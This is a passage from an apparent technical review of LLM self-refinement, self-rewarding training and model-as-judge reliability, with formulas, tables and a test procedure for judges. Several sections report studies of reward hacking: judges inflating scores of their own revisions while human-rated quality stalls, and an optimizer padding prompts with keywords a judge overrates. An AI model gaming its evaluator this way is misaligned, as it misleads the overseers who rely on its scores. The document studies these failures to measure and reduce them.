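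Some of the original gains also came from weak first prompts. In the task with 20–30 given words, Madaan and colleagues didn't clearly tell the model in the first prompt to include all of them, but in the feedback prompt they did tell it to look for missing words. ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67% in that experiment. When Huang, Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any revision. The revision loop then lowered coverage to 75.1% and raised the number of calls from one to seven.

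Revision should also be compared with a majority vote over independent answers that uses the same number of model calls. Huang, Chen and colleagues made that comparison for debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In an earlier study by Madaan and colleagues, people who compared one refined output with four unrefined ones preferred the refined output. That supports refinement on tasks judged by taste, where there is often no single answer to vote for.

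### When repeating the loop helps

Zhang's formula gives a break-even point. A revision raises average accuracy only if

$$a < \frac{R}{R + H}$$

so the better the first answers are, the harder it is for revision to pay. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and broke 19.1% of its right ones. It started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would have lost about 8 points, since the break-even point is 65%. (A first score of 17.4% is far below what this model usually reaches when it reasons step by step, so part of the gain probably makes up for a poor first attempt.)

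The same ratio shows where repeated revision leads. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, treat the loop as a chain in which each answer is right or wrong with a probability that depends only on the answer before it. If $R$ and $H$ stay fixed, then

$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1 - H) + (1 - a_t)R$$

and accuracy moves towards $R/(R+H)$ wherever it starts. Xie and colleagues simulated a weak critic, with $R = 0.15$ and $H = 0.3$, and a strong one, with $R = 0.3$ and $H = 0.1$. Accuracy settles at 33% with the weak critic and 75% with the strong one.

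Real loops usually gain less than this, because they fix the easy errors first and $R$ then falls. In Madaan and colleagues' task with given words, the average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three successive iterations.

Giving the judge better information can both increase repairs and reduce the number of correct answers it breaks. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solve competitive programming problems. Unaided self-critique raised its success rate from 7.88% to 8.36%, repairing 2.30% of all solutions and breaking 1.82%. When the same model could read unit test results before writing its critique, it reached 11.76% and broke none. Test results without a written critique gave 8.97%, so most of the gain came from the model's own reasoning about the results.

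### Measuring self-bias

A judge's score can rise as an answer is revised, even if the answer stays just as bad. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap between score and quality over ten iterations of refinement. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, and the model saw only the latest answer and feedback.

They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output, $\hat\theta_i$, and the output's true quality, $\theta_i$:

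$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a judge scores three answers 3 points too high and one answer 9 points too low. Its bias is zero, although it overrates most of what it reads. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second statistic, distance skewness. With $d_i$ for the difference on answer $i$, and measuring asymmetry around zero, it is

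$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |d_i - d_j|}{\sum_{i,j} |d_i + d_j|}$$

It equals 0 when every overestimate is matched by an underestimate of the same size, and 1 when the judge is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time. In the example with four answers, it is 0.33.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. They also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini on writing a text that contains about 30 given words and on solving competition mathematics problems. For the translations, each model listed the errors in its own output. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, on a scale from 0 (perfect) down to −25. They measured true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference, and converted its scores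 to the same scale.

Self-bias grew on all three tasks. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations increasingly high scores, while the BLEURT scores did not improve. On the task of writing texts that include given words, the texts did get better. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every word rose from about 2% at first to 20% by the fifth iteration. But the model's own estimate of that share rose faster, and progress then stalled. Once only a few words were missing, the judge tended to overlook them, so the improver had nothing to fix.

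To check the automatic scores, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the loop and after ten iterations.

| Model | Human score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after | Self-bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

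None of the three models improved measurably. GPT-4's self-bias ended close to its maximum of 15.1, which it would reach by giving a perfect score to translations that the student scored at −15.1. Its distance skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692, so the overrating also became more one-sided. The sample is small, and only one person scored it. The figures for Gemini also contain an error. Its average scores imply a starting bias of 8.38 rather than 9.62, which would make the rise slightly larger.

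### The diabetic mice

One sentence from the Yoruba set shows how the scores diverged. In the reference translation, a man says that his team now has four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the animal, the age and the direction of the change wrong. The human marker and GPT-4 both scored this translation −11.

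GPT-4 then changed "without diabetes" to "healthy". The human score fell to −12, but GPT-4 scored the revision −10 and so accepted it. In the next revision, GPT-4 described the rats as "non-diabetic" but still wrote that they had developed diabetes. Every serious mistake remained, and the human score returned to −11, but GPT-4 gave the sentence 0, a perfect score. The self-bias on this sentence had risen from 0 to 11 in two revisions.

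Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that could see the reference translation. The feedback gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. After one revision, GPT-4's translation described the mice as no longer diabetic, and after two it also gave their correct age. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 could produce a nearly perfect translation once the errors were pointed out. This tests GPT-4 as an improver, but it isn't a practical remedy because a translator has no reference to consult.

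The acceptance rule probably contributed to the rise in self-bias. GPT-4 gave −11, −10 and 0 to three sentences with almost the same meaning, so its scores were noisy. A loop that keeps a revision whenever its score goes up tends to keep revisions whose scores are too high by chance. Even if eleven versions (the first answer and ten revisions) were equally good and an unbiased judge made independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of the eleven scores would exceed the true quality by about $1.6\sigma$ on average.

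Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they only sampled answers and picked the one the model scored highest. With LLaMA2-7B, self-bias was 8.75 for a single sample and 20.9 for the best of 32. Scoring the chosen answer again in a new call would remove the part of the bias that is due to luck, but not the errors that the judge makes every time.

Some of those repeated errors seem to concern style. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase translations from another system. The paraphrases scored lower on BLEURT than the originals, but each model's self-bias increased once the text was in its own words. In the refinement loop, an automatic measure of fluency also kept rising while accuracy did not, so a judge that responds to fluent English could overrate a translation that had only become more fluent. Self-bias is a different measure from self-preference, the tendency to choose one's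 own answer over another of equal quality. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models following checkable instructions.

### Reward hacking inside the loop

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. It usually comes up in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found it in a loop that changed no weights. One model served as both author and judge, and edited 23 college application essays five times each. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and gave advice, and the author used both to write the next version. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same rubric, with three people scoring each essay.

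As a judge, GPT-3.5 scored the original essays much as people did, but it scored the edited versions far higher than people did. By the last edit, human scores were falling while the judge's scores remained high. The judge and the human raters agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one edit or later declined. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but human scores rose towards the end of the editing.

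This loop had no acceptance rule, so the gap can't come from keeping revisions that happened to score well. Pan and colleagues ran a second judge with the same weights and rubric, but gave it one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the judge's context as well as its weights.

They also varied how many past iterations the author and judge could see. With GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and human scores was clear when both saw the same number, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When one role saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a real gap. Still, giving the judge a fresh context is easy, so a developer has little reason not to do it. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since self-bias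 grew in Xu and colleagues' loop even though the model saw only the latest version.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving a loop that rewrites prompts. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords when it scored explanations, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a stock preamble full of those words. Scores rose, although the preamble added no meaning. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

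### What has changed with newer models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer. This reasoning often includes checking and second attempts, so part of the revision loop now takes place inside the first call. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer that appears in such reasoning with the final one, across eight models. According to the summary in *Med-REFL* (2025), the later reflection mostly confirms the first answer, and the final answer's correctness depends largely on the first's. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would have been more useful.

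Calling the model again to revise its answer adds little on open-ended questions. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and let each model revise over five turns. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which had about ten items on average. GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, and it wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first turn. On average, models chose to stop after three or four turns, when most of their answers still failed.

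The models revised well when told what to fix. When each prompt listed the items that the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist. Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably right, but a checklist also supplies requirements that the question may not have stated. As with the given-words task, a fairer test would also put this information in the first prompt.

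Results are better where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. These included SAT, the true-or-false logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues had used; BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The last two columns of the table are percentages of all questions.

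| Model and test | First answer | Revised | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

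On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected many wrong ones. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. If those rates held, further revision would never raise its accuracy above about 37%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote over the same number of answers, so revision may not be the best use of the extra calls.

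Revision causes smaller losses than it did in 2023, and its gains on checkable tasks are more dependable. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) finds that even models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters can keep correcting errors over several iterations while breaking few right answers. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), each of three models solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by repeatedly checking and revising its answers. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% with another method that also used extra computation. Developers can train a model to refine answers as well as to solve problems, as *ThinkTwice* (2026) does. These results mostly predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

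Revision still lowers accuracy on many ordinary tasks, at least in open models. Zhang tested 29 of them, and revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The set-up varied between models, so these counts are only a rough guide. In a more controlled comparison on BoolQ, all five revision prompts tested reduced the average accuracy of 11 models. A neutral prompt reduced it least, and prompts that pressed the model to change its answer reduced it more.

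A developer can avoid some of this harm by revising only selected answers. Zhang trained a small classifier, or gate, to select which answers to revise, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them and 86.0% with the gate. On causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1% because the gate blocked the useful revisions. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, which a developer can first use to measure $R$ and $H$ and see whether revising is worthwhile.

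## Testing whether the model judges well enough to teach itself

As with revision, whether a model can learn from its own verdicts depends on two rates, which a developer can measure before training.

### When keeping the approved answers helps

In the simplest kind of self-rewarding training, the policy answers each question several times, the judge approves or rejects each answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the approved ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $p$ the share of right answers that the judge approves, and $q$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. The share of approved answers that are right is

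$$a' = \frac{ap}{ap + (1-a)q}$$

and the change due to filtering is

$$a' - a = \frac{a(1-a)(p-q)}{ap + (1-a)q}$$

If the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the judge approves some answers, every factor except $p - q$ is positive. Filtering therefore raises accuracy if and only if the judge approves a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. A judge can have high overall accuracy without meeting this condition. If 90% of the answers are right and the judge approves everything, its verdicts are 90% accurate, but $p$ and $q$ are both 1 and filtering changes nothing.

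Suppose 70% of the answers to one kind of question are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 63 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 78% of the kept answers are right. On a harder kind of question, 20% of the answers are right, and the judge approves 50% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the model has learned a common misconception. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 10 right ones and 64 wrong ones, so 14% of the kept answers are right. Training on them would strengthen the misconception.

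| Questions | Right before filtering | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 70% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Harder | 20% | 50% | 80% | 14% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 45% | 81% | 75% | 47% |

A developer who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that the judge passes the test and go on to make the model worse on the harder questions.

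Pooling answers across questions can even make a judge look useful when, on each question, it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose it approves 90% of answers to easy questions and 50% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are right. If 90% of answers to the easy questions and 10% of those to the hard questions are right, and there are equal numbers of each, 61% of the approved answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers. The increase occurs only because the judge approves a larger share of answers to easy questions.

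### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid this problem by filtering within each question and then averaging over questions. They call the gain the generation–verification gap. For a policy $f$ and a judge $g$,

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J$ is the average quality of the answers, $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score and $w$ turns scores into weights. A filter gives weight 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. The policy's distribution after this weighting is $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. On any one question, the gain equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight, so it is positive whenever better answers tend to get higher weights.

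The gap can be measured without any training. Accuracy after training is a less reliable sign of good judging, because fine-tuning changes other things too. When Song and colleagues trained two Qwen-1.5 models on their own approved answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by more than the gap. The models had also learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

In the main experiments, Qwen, Llama and Yi models each generated 128 answers per question, and the same model then judged each answer once. The prompts included four worked examples because these were base models, without instruction training. On two sets of mathematics problems, the medium and large models always had a positive gap if they reasoned before giving a verdict. Weak models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had almost no gap, although they solved some of the problems.

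The results were very different on trivia and on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. The table gives percentages for three Qwen-2 models, and the trivia figures are for the better of two filters.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

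On trivia, even the largest model gained almost nothing from filtering. Checking a trivia answer requires the same fact as producing it, as with the latitudes of Rome and New York. On sudoku, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but little checked sudoku. Today's models would find these puzzles easy, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model can check an answer just because checking is easy in theory.

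A model can also learn to check answers that it cannot produce. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model's score for a route was based on how much training had changed the probability it gave that route. It ranked a valid route above an invalid one in 99.3% of unseen cases, yet it never produced a valid route, even for networks in its training data. They also prove that scoring every right answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one need not raise the total probability of the right answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the constant that scales the score. If that probability started at one in a billion, a hundredfold increase would still leave it too low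 for the model to find right answers by sampling.

Song and colleagues also paired judges and policies of different sizes. The gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable policies, because a stronger policy's remaining errors are harder to detect. A judge that passes the test before training may therefore fail it later.

### How the verdict is read

How a developer turns the judge's output into a score can matter as much as the choice of model. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring methods on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The first method asked the model for a score out of five, as earlier self-rewarding work had done. The second asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Llama-3.2-1B ranked 24% of the pairs correctly with the first method and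 71% with the second.

Guessing would get 50%. The judge got only 24% because it often gave both answers the same score, which Garg and colleagues counted as a failure. They also selected the best prompts for their own method, so the comparison was probably not quite even. Tied scores are still a problem, though, because they provide no training signal.

Their results varied widely by subject. Qwen2.5-7B ranked 93% of the safety pairs correctly but only 56% of the mathematics pairs. On the same mathematics pairs, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 88% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 55%. The smaller Llama probably wasn't better at mathematics, so some judges may have been responding to the style of the solutions.

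Song and colleagues found that every model they asked to score answers from 1 to 10 gave 10 most often. Raising the score needed to keep an answer increased the gap but left fewer answers to train on. The best threshold was similar across models on the same task, so a developer can look for it with a small model first, but it may not carry over to another task. Requiring an answer to pass two kinds of check also increased the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the gap was 5.3 points with a judge that only labelled answers correct or incorrect, 2.8 with one that reasoned and gave a score, and 7.7 with both.

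### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang and colleagues' theory of self-improvement explains how a model could get better without new information. They call the process sharpening, which means concentrating the policy on the answers that the model already rates most highly. The rating can come from a judge prompt, but their proofs use something simpler, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. With that as the reward, the best policy for the penalised objective used in RLHF is

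$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Rome and New York correctly two times in three. With $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 3, so odds of 2 to 1 become 8 to 1, and after training the model is right 89% of the time. If it starts out wrong two times in three, the same training reduces its accuracy from 33% to 11%. Sharpening makes the model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions where the model's most likely answer is already right.

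Huang and colleagues have some evidence that a model often judges its own answers well enough to learn from them. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. They then drew 50 answers per question from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and fine-tuned it on the most likely answer to each question. Accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. They report the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates these figures a little.

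Sharpening also requires the model to produce its most likely answer often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of $1/\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)$, where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement under further assumptions.

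In these experiments, choosing the likeliest answer sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be informative. The method also favours short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's selected answers got worse as the number of samples rose, because the shortest ones skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains than choosing the likeliest answer.

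### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers, its own log-probabilities serve as the rewards, and a loss similar to DPO's produces the next model. The main theorem limits how often the final model, $\pi_T$, lacks confidence in its own top answer, $y_T^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

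$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1 - \delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \quad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1 + \sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient. $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the next one. $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer on any prompt.

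Fu and colleagues emphasise $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, whereas a single round can fail. However, their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem supports repeated rounds less strongly than the exponential decay makes it seem.

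The theorem also doesn't show that the answers are correct. The formula doesn't include the right answer, and a model that always placed New York further north would satisfy it. A claim about accuracy needs the assumption that the model's top answer is usually right. The reward can't do much to make that true, because raising every probability to the same power leaves the answers in the same order. In practice, training on some prompts may change the order of answers to other prompts.

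Most self-rewarding systems use a judge prompt, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a judge prompt, the model can rank an unlikely answer above a likely one. This can correct an error when the model's most likely answer is wrong, but it can also introduce one when that answer is right. The only way to tell which happens more often is to compare the model's judgments with known answers.

Razin and colleagues found another weakness in rewards based on probabilities. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models and preference data. One computed its reward from the probability of the answer, and the other from a small added output layer. The probability-based rewards were usually less accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, because they depended more on the exact words, but they did about as well or better in new subjects such as mathematics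 and code.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied self-preference using news summaries. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those by other models and people at better than chance rates. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew too.

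Judges may prefer their own work because they favour text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that models rated such text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. In self-training, this matters more than a preference for the model's own work as such, because every candidate answer comes from the policy and a bonus for its own work cancels out. Some of those answers are more predictable than others, so a bonus for predictable text would still push training towards sharpening, even though the judge is told to rate quality.

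A model's preference for its own answers may also be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers largely because those answers were more often right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to favour its own answer. This happened less when models reasoned at length before judging. These results are consistent with other researchers' findings of little or no self-preference in tasks with checkable instructions.

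To test whether the judge favors its own model's answers, a developer can pair the policy's answers with another model's, keep only the pairs in which both are right or both are wrong, and count how often the judge picks the policy's. A rate well above 50% suggests self-preference, though the policy's answers may also be clearer.

### Judge size and the limits of a fixed test

When one model plays both roles, the judge is the same size as the policy. Raychev and colleagues varied the two sizes separately when training policies to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. With a judge that answered with a single letter, the five best checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter policy had an average Elo rating of 1,467 when the judge was the same size, 1,513 when it had 8 billion parameters and 1,630 when it had 14 billion. In this setting, the policy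 improved less with a judge its own size than with a larger one. Size mattered less clearly for judges that reasoned before answering, as the policy reached 1,488 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,437 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

Larger policies also seemed to stop improving sooner when trained with a small judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and then declined in rating. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they didn't test this directly.

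The researchers had already found that reasoning judges scored better on a fixed test but usually trained worse policies. They saw the same pattern across versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at intervals during its own training and measured how often each version agreed with the 32-billion-parameter reference judge about human-written stories. Agreement was 59.7% at the start, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step judge trained a better policy than the 300-step one.

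In another comparison, the policy trained with a fully trained reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. The policy trained with the original, untrained judge ended higher, at 542, although that judge was only 60% accurate on the fixed test. The trained judges did produce policies with higher peak ratings, so the fixed test had some value.

A likely reason for these reversals is that the judge was tested on stories written by people, but in training it scored stories written by the policy. Those stories changed as the policy learned what the judge rewarded. A judge with 82% accuracy on human stories may make most of its mistakes on the kind of story the policy learns to write. Some of the reversals may also come from biases in the reference judge, a learned model that matched Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs.

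### A case of weak judgment: safety research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, a task with no answer key. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident. A model is right if it ranks the two proposals in the same order as that researcher.

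The researchers needed the discussions because their first scores hardly agreed. Other researchers shared the initial preferences only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final test. That estimate combines scores from people who had often read only one of the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

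The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models can't be distinguished from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

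Part of the problem was the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

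Those 18 pairs are the most relevant to self-training, because DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If this score and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the same-prompt pairs. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but a judge that is wrong more often than right would train the policy in the wrong direction. This problem wouldn't be visible in the overall score, just as the results on the harder questions weren't visible in the combined row of the table above.

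The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to test them. Still, a developer would have little reason to expect a model to get better at proposing safety research by training on its own judgments.

### A test to run before training

These results suggest a procedure that needs only a modest number of labelled answers.

1. **Collect questions of every kind that the training will use.** Each needs an external check, such as a known answer, a program's tests or labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. Where people supply the labels, have two of them work separately and measure how often they agree. Keep these questions out of the training data.

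2. **Draw the answers from the policy itself**, several per question, with the same settings as in training. A public benchmark mostly contains other writers' answers and may not include the policy's typical mistakes.

3. **Run the exact judge prompt that the training will use**, and calculate $p$, $q$ and the gap for each kind of question. Filter within questions before averaging. If the training will use comparisons, measure how often the judge prefers the right answer in pairs that answer the same question, and count ties separately.

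4. **Work out the margin of error.** If the judge approves 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, 50 of each are too few to show a real difference, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 9 points. With 200 of each it is about 4 points. Several answers to one question tend to share their errors, so 200 answers to 20 questions tell the developer much less than 200 answers to 200 questions.

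5. **Change things that shouldn't matter.** Swap the order of the answers, paraphrase them, and pad some with text that adds nothing. Run the self-preference test if the training data will include answers from other sources. If the verdicts often change, the policy can probably learn to exploit whatever changed them.

6. **Compare the judge with cheaper signals**, such as a majority vote over the same answers. If the vote gives as large a gap, the judge isn't worth its cost. Test a different model as judge too, particularly on the questions that the policy always gets wrong.

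7. **Train briefly with each judge that passes**, and have a grader from outside the loop score the policy at several checkpoints. Raychev and colleagues' best judge on the fixed test was not their best judge for training, and some of their policies peaked early, so one score at the end could mislead.

If $p$ is clearly higher than $q$ on only some kinds of question, the developer can train on those and either leave out the rest or check them externally. The measurements apply only to the current policy, so the developer should repeat them on fresh answers after each round.

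## Training a model on its own revised answers

Filtering can only select from the answers that a model has already written, but a revision can be better than any of them. Several methods train a model on its revisions in the same way. The model answers a prompt $x$ with $y$, a criticism $c$ follows, and the model revises its answer to $y'$. The developer then trains the model to give the revision from the plain prompt, usually by minimising

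$$-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

This loss leaves out the first answer and the criticism, so the trained model doesn't need them. But it also treats every revision as correct, even if the criticism behind it was wrong.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harmfulness. They instead wrote roughly ten principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples for the prompts.

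They started from a model that they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and nothing else, so it often complied with harmful requests. The first stage had five steps:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful output.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a principle from the constitution.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a randomly drawn principle.
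5. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then writes a critique, saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It revises its answer to advise against the idea and warn of legal trouble. The training data pair the user's request with this revision, as if it had been the first answer. Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it was asked to revise directly.

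The second stage resembles RLHF, with a model's preferences in place of people's. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge reads both, along with a principle, and chooses the better one in a multiple-choice format. Bai and colleagues trained a separate preference model on these choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

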